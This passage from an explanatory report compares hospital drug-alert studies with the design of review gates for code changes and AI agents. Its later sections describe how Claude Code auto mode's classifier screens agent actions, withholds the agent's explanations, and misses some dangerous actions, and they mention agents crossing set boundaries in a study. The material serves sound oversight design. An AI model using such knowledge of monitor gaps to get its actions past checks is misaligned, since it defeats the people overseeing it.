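| 1 | Drop one of the two drugs (a hard stop) | 0.4% |
| 2 | Drop one, or give a reason for keeping both | 22.7% |
| 3 | Nothing; a note appeared on the prescribing screen | 76.9% |

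Tiering therefore both made the worst combinations impossible to order and stopped just over three quarters of the alerts in the clinics from interrupting doctors.

The two hospitals had very different acceptance rates.

| Alerts that doctors accepted | Tiered hospital | Untiered hospital |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The 100% acceptance rate reflects the software's design, since a doctor facing a hard stop can't place the order without dropping a drug. Hard stops can prevent dangerous prescriptions, but this rate doesn't show whether doctors paid attention to the alerts, because it would have been 100% even if nobody had read them.

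Hard stops were also too rare to explain the overall gap. They made up 0.2% of alerts at the tiered hospital, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Overriding Alerts…Like Surfin’ the Web* (2009). Raising their acceptance from 34% to 100% adds about a tenth of a percentage point to the overall acceptance rate.

The moderately severe alerts are a better test, because doctors at both hospitals could override them. Both hospitals also used the same list of interactions, so their results are roughly comparable. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, another slide from the conference, attributes the higher acceptance at the tiered hospital to less alert fatigue, since doctors there were interrupted less often. We would expect higher acceptance there if minor alerts draw attention away from more serious ones or make overriding a habit.

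But the doctors, patients and ordering software may have differed too, and Paterno and colleagues had no measurements from before the tiered hospital introduced its tiers. The setting can matter a lot. The clinics used the same three tiers over the same year, yet their doctors accepted 46% of moderately severe alerts, 17 points more than at the tiered hospital. That difference is nearly as large as the 19-point gap between the two hospitals. Clinics and hospital wards probably differ more than two teaching hospitals do, but differences other than tiering could easily explain some of the 19 points.

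The systems may also have counted acceptance differently. In the tiered clinics, a doctor could keep the new order and choose "Will D/C pre-existing drug" (discontinue the older one) from a list of reasons, which counted as accepting the alert. If the untiered hospital's software lacked that option, some doctors there who later stopped the older drug would have counted as overriding the alert.

Doctors at the untiered hospital still took severity into account, accepting the most severe alerts at more than three times the rate of the others. But they also overrode two thirds of the alerts about drug combinations that the health system's experts thought nobody should prescribe.

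Higher acceptance doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. When doctors in the clinics overrode an alert, the reason they gave most often was that they would monitor the patient as recommended, which can be the right response to a moderate risk. But the recorded reasons aren't fully reliable. For one pair of drugs, doctors chose "Will adjust dose as recommended" 27 times, although the alert didn't recommend a dose.

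The result for moderate alerts suggests that developers using a review gate would act on more ordinary bug reports if cosmetic findings stopped interrupting them. The size of the improvement would probably differ, because it depends on how many interruptions the gate removes and how accurate the remaining findings are.

### Taking one tier out of the queue

A hospital that simply switched off its less serious drug interaction alerts saw a much smaller change. Knight and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, compared the five months before and after the switch at a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore. The share of medication orders that triggered an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. The share of those orders that doctors and other staff cancelled in response rose from 5.3% to 7.4%.

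Some orders triggered as many as 21 alerts, so the researchers separately analysed orders with only one alert to see which type people were responding to.

| Type of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 2.1% of 19,217 | 3.9% of 4,461 |
| Drug allergy | 21.4% of 2,274 | 17.9% of 2,199 |
| Duplicate order | 7.7% of 18,544 | 7.7% of 23,290 |
| Past adverse reaction | 22.1% of 104 | 26.9% of 208 |

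Acceptance of interaction alerts nearly doubled, but people may not have changed their behaviour, because the earlier figure covers intermediate and severe alerts while the later one covers only severe alerts. Suppose the first period also had 4,461 severe alerts and staff accepted the same 3.9% of them, or about 175. The other 14,756 alerts would then have been intermediate, with 223 acceptances, a rate of 1.5%. The combined rate would be the 2.1% in the table. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that they might have found no difference if they had been able to compare severe alerts alone.

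The change spared the hospital's staff nearly 15,000 interruptions, but by the same calculation, alerts may also have led staff to cancel about 220 fewer orders. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on how many of those cancellations would have protected a patient, which the study didn't measure.

Allergy and duplicate alerts are a fairer test of whether people pay more attention when they are interrupted less, because the hospital left those alerts unchanged. Acceptance of duplicate alerts stayed the same, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell slightly. Acceptance of adverse-reaction alerts rose, but the rise was small enough to be chance. This is evidence against the idea that fewer interruptions automatically make people more attentive to the other alerts.

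Many unhelpful alerts remained, however. After the change, 77% of the single alerts were about duplicate orders, and the software raised one even for drugs that doctors commonly reorder several times a day. A severe interaction still appeared in the same window as a duplicate, in the same font and colour, and staff had to click "Details" to see how severe it was. The hospital had reduced the number of alerts but had not separated them by severity. A code gate that dropped its naming rules but kept hundreds of formatting warnings in the same list as its security findings might get an equally modest result.

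*Reduction of clinical support warnings through recategorization of severity levels* (Parke, Santiago and colleagues, 2015) tested a more selective change. An expert panel reviewed the 201 most frequent interaction alerts in a medical centre's system and lowered the severity of 99. Overrides fell by only 6%. Reported medication errors involving significant interactions didn't change significantly, but the researchers followed the new system for just a month, too short to detect a change in rare errors.

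### A top tier full of false alarms

Even when a system separates alerts by severity, people can still override most of those in the top tier. University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium sorts drug interactions into three levels, much as Paterno's clinics did, and an expert group decides which belong in the top level. To override a "very severe" alert, a doctor must write a reason and confirm it with a password. Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022), in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, found that doctors still overrode 88.2% of 38,409 such alerts over two years.

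Most of these overrides seem to have been correct. Hospital pharmacists reviewed 14,320 of them and recommended changing the treatment in 453 cases, or 3.2%.

Half of the alerts concerned a patient with prescriptions for two types of blood thinner. Taking them together is dangerous, so the severity label was reasonable. But the software checked for interacting drugs within seven days on either side of a new prescription, whether or not the patient would take them at the same time. Doctors often switch a patient from one blood thinner to another, and each switch could trigger an alert. Pharmacists reviewed 8,159 overrides of this type and found only 88 patients who were due to receive both drugs together.

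A security scanner makes a similar mistake if it blocks a pull request for containing a vulnerable library that the change is meant to replace. The finding has high severity but low confidence, and moving it to a separate queue doesn't make it more likely to be real.

Another third of the alerts were about pairs of drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. Doctors often overrode these because the patient's heart tracing was normal or because they were already monitoring it. The software didn't take the tracing into account.

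Fixing one bad rule, the one for blood thinners, would have improved the tier considerably. Pharmacists recommended a change after 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, or 5.9% if blood thinners are excluded. Some interactions were far more informative, such as an epilepsy drug combined with a certain class of antibiotics, for which the figure was 16%.

Doctors may have been quite good at finding the real problems in this noisy tier. If the reviewed overrides were typical, about 1,070 of the 33,888 overridden alerts needed action. Doctors accepted another 4,521 alerts. Even if all of those were real, only about 15% of the very severe alerts mattered, and doctors acted on about 80% of the ones that did. Both figures would be lower if some accepted alerts were false. Doctors would therefore have missed at least about 20% of the real problems, which is poor for a tier reserved for the gravest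 risks.

In a survey, 88% of the doctors who replied considered the alert system at least moderately useful, although only about one in ten of those invited took part. Among those who answered each question, 36% named the blood-thinner alert as the least useful and 31% named it as the most useful. A team that asked its developers which checks to demote could get equally contradictory answers, and would learn more by measuring how often each check is right.

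### Making an override harder

Requiring more effort to override an alert should prevent people from dismissing it by reflex. Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan requires more effort than Leuven does. When its software detects a drug combination that the official instructions warn against, the doctor has to contact a hospital pharmacist for a password that changes daily, then enter it with a reason.

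*Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) examined a year of these alerts. The log contained 1,449 alerts, but many were repeats, partly because some doctors thought the "cancel" button would dismiss the alert when it cancelled their order. Counting repeats for the same doctor, patient and drugs only once left 170 cases. Doctors cancelled the order in 59 cases and overrode the alert in 111, or 65%.

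Doctors had to contact a pharmacist to override these alerts, so the overrides were deliberate. The most common involved two types of drug that lower blood fats, which doctors kept in 35 cases and cancelled in eight. A gate that required this much effort from developers could presumably prevent most reflex approvals too, but it probably wouldn't eliminate overrides, because people who know about a risk can still decide to take it.

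The doctors may have been right, since their patients' records showed no incidents from the drug combinations for up to 28 months afterwards. But with only 111 cases, an incident rate of nearly 3% could have produced none by chance, and a record may not identify a drug interaction as the cause of a problem.

The extra step didn't produce useful explanations. Nearly every doctor chose "others" from the list of reasons, and Nasuhara and colleagues suggest this may be negligence. They also worry that obtaining passwords burdens doctors, and propose silencing an alert for a while after a doctor overrides it for the same patient and drugs. The burden was small, at 170 distinct cases a year among about 550 doctors. A code gate that required a phone call for 19 changes in every thousand would be far more disruptive, and developers might try to bypass it.

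### When a hard stop delays treatment

A hard stop prevents both careless and justified exceptions. *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomized trial that Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues published in 2010. The trial concerned prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in people taking warfarin. It assigned 1,971 doctors and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals to two groups. In the control group, pharmacists continued to phone anyone who prescribed the drugs together. In the other group, the software blocked the order.

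The block was nearly a hard stop. Doctors saw a message that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. They could bypass the block by calling the pharmacy or by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent one particular kind of pneumonia.

Clinicians gave up the order (did not place it again within ten minutes) after 57% of 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of 148 alerts in the control group, where the software recorded alerts without displaying them. The ten-minute limit may have favoured the block, because a pharmacist's call could come later. Still, the difference is large, and random assignment makes it much stronger evidence of causation than the comparison between Paterno's two hospitals.

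The researchers also looked each month for patients who had gone without a drug they needed, and found four in the group with the block.

- One patient received the antibiotic three days late.
- A critically ill patient didn't get the antibiotic as a preventive treatment.
- Two patients received warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days.

The alerts involved only 52 patients in that group, so about one in 13 had a delay or omission. The university's ethics board considered this serious enough to stop the trial early. Before the trial, the same board had been so confident in the block that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical.

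The patients' records showed no infection or clotting problem that the delays could have caused. The researchers also did not establish how many episodes of bleeding the block prevented. The trial therefore shows that a near-hard stop can disrupt necessary treatment, but not that this one did more harm than good.

The block also became less effective over time. Clinicians gave up the order most often in the first three months. The share of orders they gave up then declined steadily, though it remained higher than in the control group. Even a block that people can't click past may lose some of its effect as they learn to work around it.

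Paterno's clinics put the same two drugs in the middle tier, where doctors could override the alert by giving a reason. Doctors accepted 110 of 260 alerts about the pair, or 42%. The clinics treated outpatients and counted acceptance differently, so this rate isn't directly comparable with Philadelphia's 57%. Still, it suggests that an alert people can override may achieve much of what a near-hard stop does, with less risk of keeping a patient from a drug they need.

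The clinics reserved hard stops for drug combinations with almost no legitimate use, such as Viagra with nitrates, a type of heart drug. In a year, 1,510 clinicians encountered only 73 hard stops, or about one for every 21 clinicians.

The table brings together the most severe alerts in these hospitals.

| Hospital or group | What an override required | Alerts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Van De Sijpe and colleagues | A written reason and a password | 12% |
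| Paterno and colleagues, untiered | A typed reason | 34% |
| Nasuhara and colleagues | A pharmacist's password and a reason | 35% |
| Strom and Schinnar | A call to the pharmacy, or one approved reason | 57% |
| Paterno and colleagues, tiered | Not possible | 100% |

Acceptance doesn't always rise with the effort of overriding an alert. Overriding took more effort at Leuven than at Paterno's untiered hospital, but Leuven's acceptance rate was much lower, probably because so many of its alerts were false. The hospitals also had different lists of severe interactions and different ways of counting, so the designs can't be ranked from the table.

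A hard stop makes most sense for actions an AI agent should never need to take, such as posting customers' passwords on a public site. It makes less sense for deleting a production table, which is sometimes part of the task. The equivalent of a delayed antibiotic would be an agent that finds the fix for a payment outage overnight but hits a hard stop on changes to payment code, leaving the service down until someone wakes up.

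### What happens to the minor findings

One objection to tiering is that people will ignore the lower tiers. Patient Safety Solutions compares non-interrupting alerts to web page advertisements, and cites research by Lo and colleagues in which such alerts failed to get doctors to order recommended lab tests. Google's developers also ignored compiler warnings that didn't stop a build.

Other hospitals have had better results. Bell and colleagues found four studies that used only passive alerts, which appear without requiring a response, and all four reported better prescribing. None of the four was a randomized trial, and researchers may be less likely to publish failures, so these results show only that people don't always ignore passive alerts.

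How much the objection matters depends on what the lower tier contains. In Paterno's clinics, it included warnings about taking warfarin with aspirin, which both make bleeding more likely, so patients could come to harm if doctors overlooked those warnings. When a developer overlooks a note about a variable name, the code is only slightly harder to read. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep ordinary bugs out of the advisory tier, but a weak one for making cosmetic findings block.

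Another objection is that small defects accumulate. One confusing name does little harm, but thousands can slow down everyone who works on the code and make a serious bug harder to spot. In the earlier example of 1,000 changes with 400 cosmetic findings, a team that fixed none of the findings would have 4,000 after 10,000 changes. The hospital studies can't resolve this objection, because one patient's minor drug interaction doesn't add to the next patient's, whereas untidy code stays in the codebase.

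A team can control the total number of cosmetic findings, however, without blocking individual changes. A formatter can fix many of them automatically, and an agent can work through the rest once a week. If the backlog exceeds an agreed limit, the team can make time to reduce it. Blocking each change would also control the backlog, but reviewers looking for serious defects would again see the 400 cosmetic findings. This argument is weaker for design problems, such as duplicated logic, because no formatter can remove them and they become harder to fix as other code comes to depend on them.

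The hardest objection to answer is that several minor findings can add up to a serious one. Knight and colleagues cite a study of drugs that lengthen the QT interval, a measure of how long the heart takes to reset between beats. A long interval can lead to a dangerous abnormal rhythm. Limiting alerts to drugs that obviously lengthen it would have identified fewer than half of the patients at risk, without making the alerts more precise. A patient's other drugs and illnesses also contribute to the risk, so a system that rates each drug separately can miss it.

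Software has similar combinations. Suppose a login page shows a different error when a username doesn't exist, the service allows unlimited login attempts, and the password rules permit six-character passwords. A gate might rate each finding as minor, but together the flaws let an attacker collect valid usernames and guess passwords until one works.

A separate check should look for dangerous combinations of minor findings and raise a single severe finding when it detects one. This is better than mixing all findings in one queue, where a reviewer would still have to notice three related items among hundreds. A fixed rule is enough for known combinations. Unknown ones are harder to detect, since 30 minor findings contain 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible groups of three. A judge could read the whole list in a separate call and report any group that creates a serious risk, though a team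 would need to test how many it misses.

A combination check can work only if the gate keeps its minor findings. Switching off a whole tier, as the Baltimore hospital did, would be risky here if it also stopped the software from recording those findings. The gate can hide a finding from reviewers and still pass it to the combination check. The check should also include findings from earlier changes, because an agent might introduce the error message in one pull request and remove the limit on login attempts in another a month later.

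## How is a separated gate built and tested?

A separated gate lets routine work through quickly and reserves its strictest checks for work that could do serious harm. Claude Code's auto mode applies this idea to an agent's actions, which a classifier reviews in place of the user. Anthropic launched it as a research preview on 24 March 2026, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and has published its design and error rates. A gate for code changes can reuse much of the design.

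### Which actions auto mode reviews

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three groups of actions.

1. Tools that only read or search files run without review, because they can't change anything. Users can also approve narrow commands in advance.
2. Edits to files inside the project run without review, because people can inspect and undo them through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

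Anthropic's current documentation adds exceptions, such as protected files that the classifier reviews even when they are inside the project. If the classifier fails to return a usable answer, Claude Code blocks the action.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue for a bad decision. The classifier did worse on a test set of dangerous actions when it also received the explanations and tool output. A version that received only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

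Anthropic's configuration guide uses "hard deny" rules for categories of action that are never approved. The built-in one covers sending private data to outsiders. Most other dangerous actions fall under "soft deny" rules, which the user can lift by asking for that exact action, so a request to clean up a repository doesn't authorize overwriting its history. The user can still get around a hard deny by leaving auto mode or running the command personally.

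### Fewer false blocks, more misses

The classifier works in two stages. The first outputs yes or no without reasoning and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about the actions the first flagged and clears those it considers safe. Anthropic published the classifier's error rates in March 2026.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
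|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can't reduce misses because it can only remove blocks. It removed about 95% of the false blocks, along with about 11% of the correct blocks on the 52 real cases. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

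Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 harmless actions and 10 dangerous ones. The second stage prevents 810 false blocks but lets about one more dangerous action through. By that count alone, it is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous action is less than about 780 times as bad as a false block. A false block usually means the agent has to make one more attempt, whereas a missed action could delete a production database, so the second stage might seem to do more harm than good.

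But after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and goes back to asking the user to approve actions. A session would reach 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions at a false-block rate of 8.5%, and after about 5,000 at 0.4%. Without the second stage, users would soon be approving routine commands again, and the planted-command study suggests that they would miss most of the dangerous ones.

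If nobody is available to answer, the gate needs another fallback. In March, auto mode ended an unattended run after repeated blocks. It now leaves the action blocked and lets the agent continue, so a team should read the record of blocked actions afterwards.

These error rates depend heavily on the agent's work. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests that deliberately left unclear how far the agent could go. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far, or 70.3% counting only the actions that the classifier reviewed. Among the reviewed actions, it also blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. This was a stress test, so the rates don't contradict Anthropic's, but they show why a team should measure a gate on its own work.

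Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In its August update, the miss rate on a set of synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The share of sessions with a block can't show how many dangers a classifier stopped, because false blocks count too. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one block.

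### A gate for code changes

Auto mode has no cosmetic checks, so its error rates aren't evidence of what separating cosmetic from safety-critical checks would achieve. A gate for code changes has to handle both kinds. The steps below combine the better-supported ideas from earlier sections with some design judgments.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Let a formatter fix cosmetic faults | Design judgment, supported by simple arithmetic |
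| Show remaining style findings as advice, up to a limit | Mixed indirect evidence; the limit is a judgment |
| Block on a small set of safety checks | Indirect evidence from software companies and hospitals |
| Have the judge run those checks separately | Mixed evidence |
| Require a named person and a reason for each override | Evidence that some overrides are necessary; the rest is a judgment |

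In the earlier example of an agent that fixes a web service's login sessions, the gate first runs a formatter, which corrects spacing and quotation marks without needing approval. The formatter should make only edits that can't change how the program behaves. Renaming a function can break other code that uses it, so the gate should only suggest name changes. Tests run after the formatter, in case it makes a mistake.

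The gate then shows a few of the remaining style findings without blocking the change. Anthropic's guide to its code reviewer suggests showing at most five minor comments and a count of the rest. It also suggests leaving out anything a linter already enforces and not reporting new minor findings after the first review. This advice comes from a supplier and is not a tested rule. The hospital studies give mixed support for reducing interruptions.

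A limit is probably more important when an AI model writes the comments. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), which classified 18,000 code reviews, found that 44.4% of human reviewers' comments concerned correctness and reliability, while AI reviewers, by comparison, gave too much weight to lower-priority matters. The gate should still store the findings it hides so that the combination check can use them.

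The safety checks come next. For the login service, they might cover leaked credentials, missing access checks, deletion of customer data and removal of security tests. They should run on every change, and the gate should block the change if one of them crashes. A change can still proceed if a style check crashes.

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a working gate that resembles this one. Up to seven AI reviewers each cover a subject, such as security or documentation, and a coordinating model removes duplicates and decides how severe each finding is. A critical finding blocks the change. A single warning doesn't, but the change can lose its approval if several warnings together suggest a risk.

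Cloudflare normally assigns one general reviewer and the coordinator to a change of up to ten lines, unless a file's name suggests that it affects security. These reviews cost $0.20 on average, compared with $1.68 for the full set of reviewers. But a one-line edit to an ordinary configuration file can make private data public. A separate security call is cheap enough to be worth running on small changes too.

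Whether a finding blocks should depend on its severity, not on which reviewer raised it. In Cloudflare's breakdown of a month's findings, the code quality reviewer produced 6,460 of the 7,425 critical findings and the security reviewer produced 484. Cloudflare doesn't report how many were real, so some of the 6,460 may have been rated too severely, but a gate that blocked only on the security reviewer's findings could have let serious faults through.

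The judge should assess each safety criterion in a separate call. Cloudflare first gave one model a general prompt and got vague suggestions and invented errors. It then switched to specialists, each with a list of things to ignore, and now averages 1.2 findings per review. Cloudflare also added the coordinator and other filters, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Separate calls are an inexpensive precaution, since the studies of AI judges found no consistent gain in accuracy from them.

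A team could also copy auto mode's two stages, a quick check followed by a more careful one. A security specialist should then review a random sample of the findings that the second stage clears. Otherwise, the team would not know how many real defects that stage was discarding.

### Who can override a block

At Cloudflare, a human reviewer can force an approval by writing "break glass" in a comment. Reviewers did this on 288 of 48,095 merge requests (proposed changes) in a month, or 0.6%. Most merge requests were probably never blocked, so that rate is a poor measure of how people respond to a block. If the 7,425 critical findings came from as many merge requests, overrides would amount to about 4% of those. If they came from only 1,500, the figure would be 19%. The 288 overrides don't include cases where developers replied "won't fix" to a finding, which the system treats as resolved.

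In the proposed gate, someone other than the person who gave the agent its task must approve each override and write a reason for it. The override should name the finding it applies to and cover only the current version of the change. The agent must not be able to grant overrides. A hard stop should apply only where no legitimate exception is likely.

The hospital studies suggest that asking for a reason won't by itself prevent careless overrides. Recording who overrode a check and why mainly lets the team judge later whether the override was right, so the requirement only adds work unless someone reads a sample of the overrides.

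### Promoting and demoting checks

A new check should start by recording its findings without showing them to developers. Someone who knows the code then marks a sample as real or false. The team should let the check block changes only if it meets all of these conditions:

- A miss could cause serious or irreversible harm.
- The check's precision is above the break-even threshold, including the cost of lost trust.
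- It catches planted examples of the problem.
- A developer who receives a false block has a quick way to dispute it.

The second condition follows from the cost formula, and the others are design judgments. Google's criteria for checks that can stop a build are stricter about false alarms.

The sample needs to be large enough to reveal an unreliable check. *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write static-analysis checks, allows at most 25% false positives in a sample of up to ten warnings, among other requirements. But if 40% of a check's findings are false, a sample of ten still has about a 17% chance of containing two or fewer false ones and so meeting the limit. The next table shows how many findings a team must examine, with all of them proving real, to be 95% confident that the false share is below a chosen limit.

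| Limit on false findings | Findings to examine |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

A check for a catastrophic problem may block at a much lower precision, so it doesn't need to pass such a demanding test.

Developers' acceptance of a check's findings is a poor reason to make it blocking. Lin and colleagues found acceptance rates of 60% to 87.5% in a few categories with few comments, including naming, visual layout and testing, compared with 36.5% for comments about how the code works. This pattern makes sense because a name is easy to change. A team that chose blocking checks by acceptance alone could therefore block changes over naming before it blocked them over bugs.

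Demotion also needs different rules for cosmetic and safety-critical checks. A cosmetic check can be silenced when it isn't worth people's time. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) reports that Google asked 15 developers to rate about 370 comments from an AI reviewer. Some comments were correct but trivial, such as one about a missing full stop, and the team suppressed comments that weren't useful.

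If a safety check raises too many false blocks, the team should first try to repair its rule, as the hospital at Leuven could have done with its blood-thinner alert. If that fails, the findings should go to a specialist with their severity unchanged. Frequent overrides are a reason to examine the check but not enough to demote it, because the people overriding it may be wrong. A long period without findings isn't enough either. The team can plant an example of the problem to find out whether the check still works.

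A named owner should approve each promotion or demotion and record the reason.

### Planting defects

Serious defects are usually too rare for a team to test a gate by waiting for them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared coding agents given written rules, with and without an enforced gate. Even with neutral instructions and no gate, the agents crossed a boundary in only 4 of 60 runs, and all of the study's comparisons were inconclusive. In the earlier example, where 10 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious defect, a team would need 10,400 changes to obtain 104 serious defects, and it wouldn't know about the ones that everybody missed.

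Planting known defects solves both problems. *First Come First Served* (2022) used this method to study whether a file's position affects code review. It put two defects in a five-file change, randomly chose which would appear in the first file and which in the last, and didn't tell participants about them.

A company could compare a mixed gate with a separated one over three months by randomly assigning each reviewer to one gate and distributing the work at random among the reviewers. Having each reviewer use both gates would be simpler, but habits formed in the mixed queue could carry over to the separated one and hide a real difference. Both gates must use the same detectors so that only the sorting and presentation of findings differ.

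The company would then add serious defects to some otherwise sound changes. Some of the defects should trigger a safety check, to test whether reviewers heed the block. Others should be missed by every check, to test whether a short list of findings makes reviewers stop searching. Reviewers should agree in advance to a test with planted defects, without knowing when the defects will appear. A final control that reviewers can't see must prevent any planted defect from reaching users.

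The experiment also needs safe changes that resemble the dangerous ones, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every defect. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) similarly tests automated guardrails on the same operation under different authorizations. A code experiment could pair a change that removes an access check with one that moves the check to another file.

The company should record the following results for each gate.

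| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Catch rate | Share of planted defects that reviewers stop, with flagged and unflagged defects counted separately |
| Override rate by tier | Share of findings at each severity that reviewers override, with real and false findings counted separately |
| Delay | Median time from submission to merging, and the time for the slowest 5% |
| Later defects | Bugs traced to accepted changes within 90 days, by severity |

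A low override rate is good only when the blocks are correct. If reviewers with the separated gate stop overriding false blocks as well as correct ones, the gate may have made overriding too difficult. If they catch more of the flagged defects but fewer of the unflagged ones, the short list is probably making them complacent.

With only two groups, the company couldn't tell whether any improvement came from separating the findings or from having fewer of them. A third group could use a mixed queue from which a formatter had already removed the same cosmetic faults. If this group did as well as the separated one, formatting alone would be enough. The mixed and separated gates should otherwise use the same judge and override procedure, to isolate the effect of separation.

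### How many planted defects are enough?

Suppose reviewers catch 14% of flagged planted defects with the mixed gate, and the company wants to be able to detect a rise to 30%. The 14% is close to the share of dangerous commands that people refused in Anthropic's study. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the number of independent cases in each group is approximately:

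n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.14, p₂ is 0.30 and p̄ is their average, 0.22, which gives about 104 cases per group. Detecting a smaller improvement takes many more cases, as does detecting a similar improvement from a starting point near 50%.

| Catch rate, mixed gate | Catch rate, separated gate | Cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 20% | 614 |
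| 14% | 30% | 104 |
| 14% | 40% | 45 |
| 50% | 65% | 170 |

The last row may be more realistic for code review, since the unaided developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment found about half of the planted faults. Only 32 of the 82 developers invited to that experiment completed at least one review. A company that tests its own reviewers during their normal work should reach the numbers above more easily.

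The cases must also be independent. *Same Operation, Different Permission* has 160 test inputs but only 40 test scenarios, each paired with four different authorizations. Three defects given to one reviewer also provide less information than three given to different reviewers. The required number of cases therefore grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of defects per reviewer and ρ is the correlation between results from the same reviewer. With three defects each and a correlation of 0.2, the 104 cases become about 146, or 49 reviewers per group. Reusing the same few defects for many reviewers would reduce the information further.

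If each reviewer also gets three unflagged defects and handles ten changes a week, about 5% of their changes over three months will contain a planted defect. That is five times the rate in the earlier example and could make reviewers unusually alert. Planting fewer defects per reviewer would be more realistic but require more reviewers.

Measuring later defects requires a far larger trial. If one serious defect slips through per 1,000 changes, detecting a fall to one per 2,000 would take about 47,000 changes per gate. Most companies could use this measure only as a warning that something had gone badly wrong.

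Delays can do harm much sooner. The hospital trial of a near-hard stop ended early because the stop caused delays. Before starting, the company should therefore decide how long the gate may hold up an urgent fix and who can stop the experiment.
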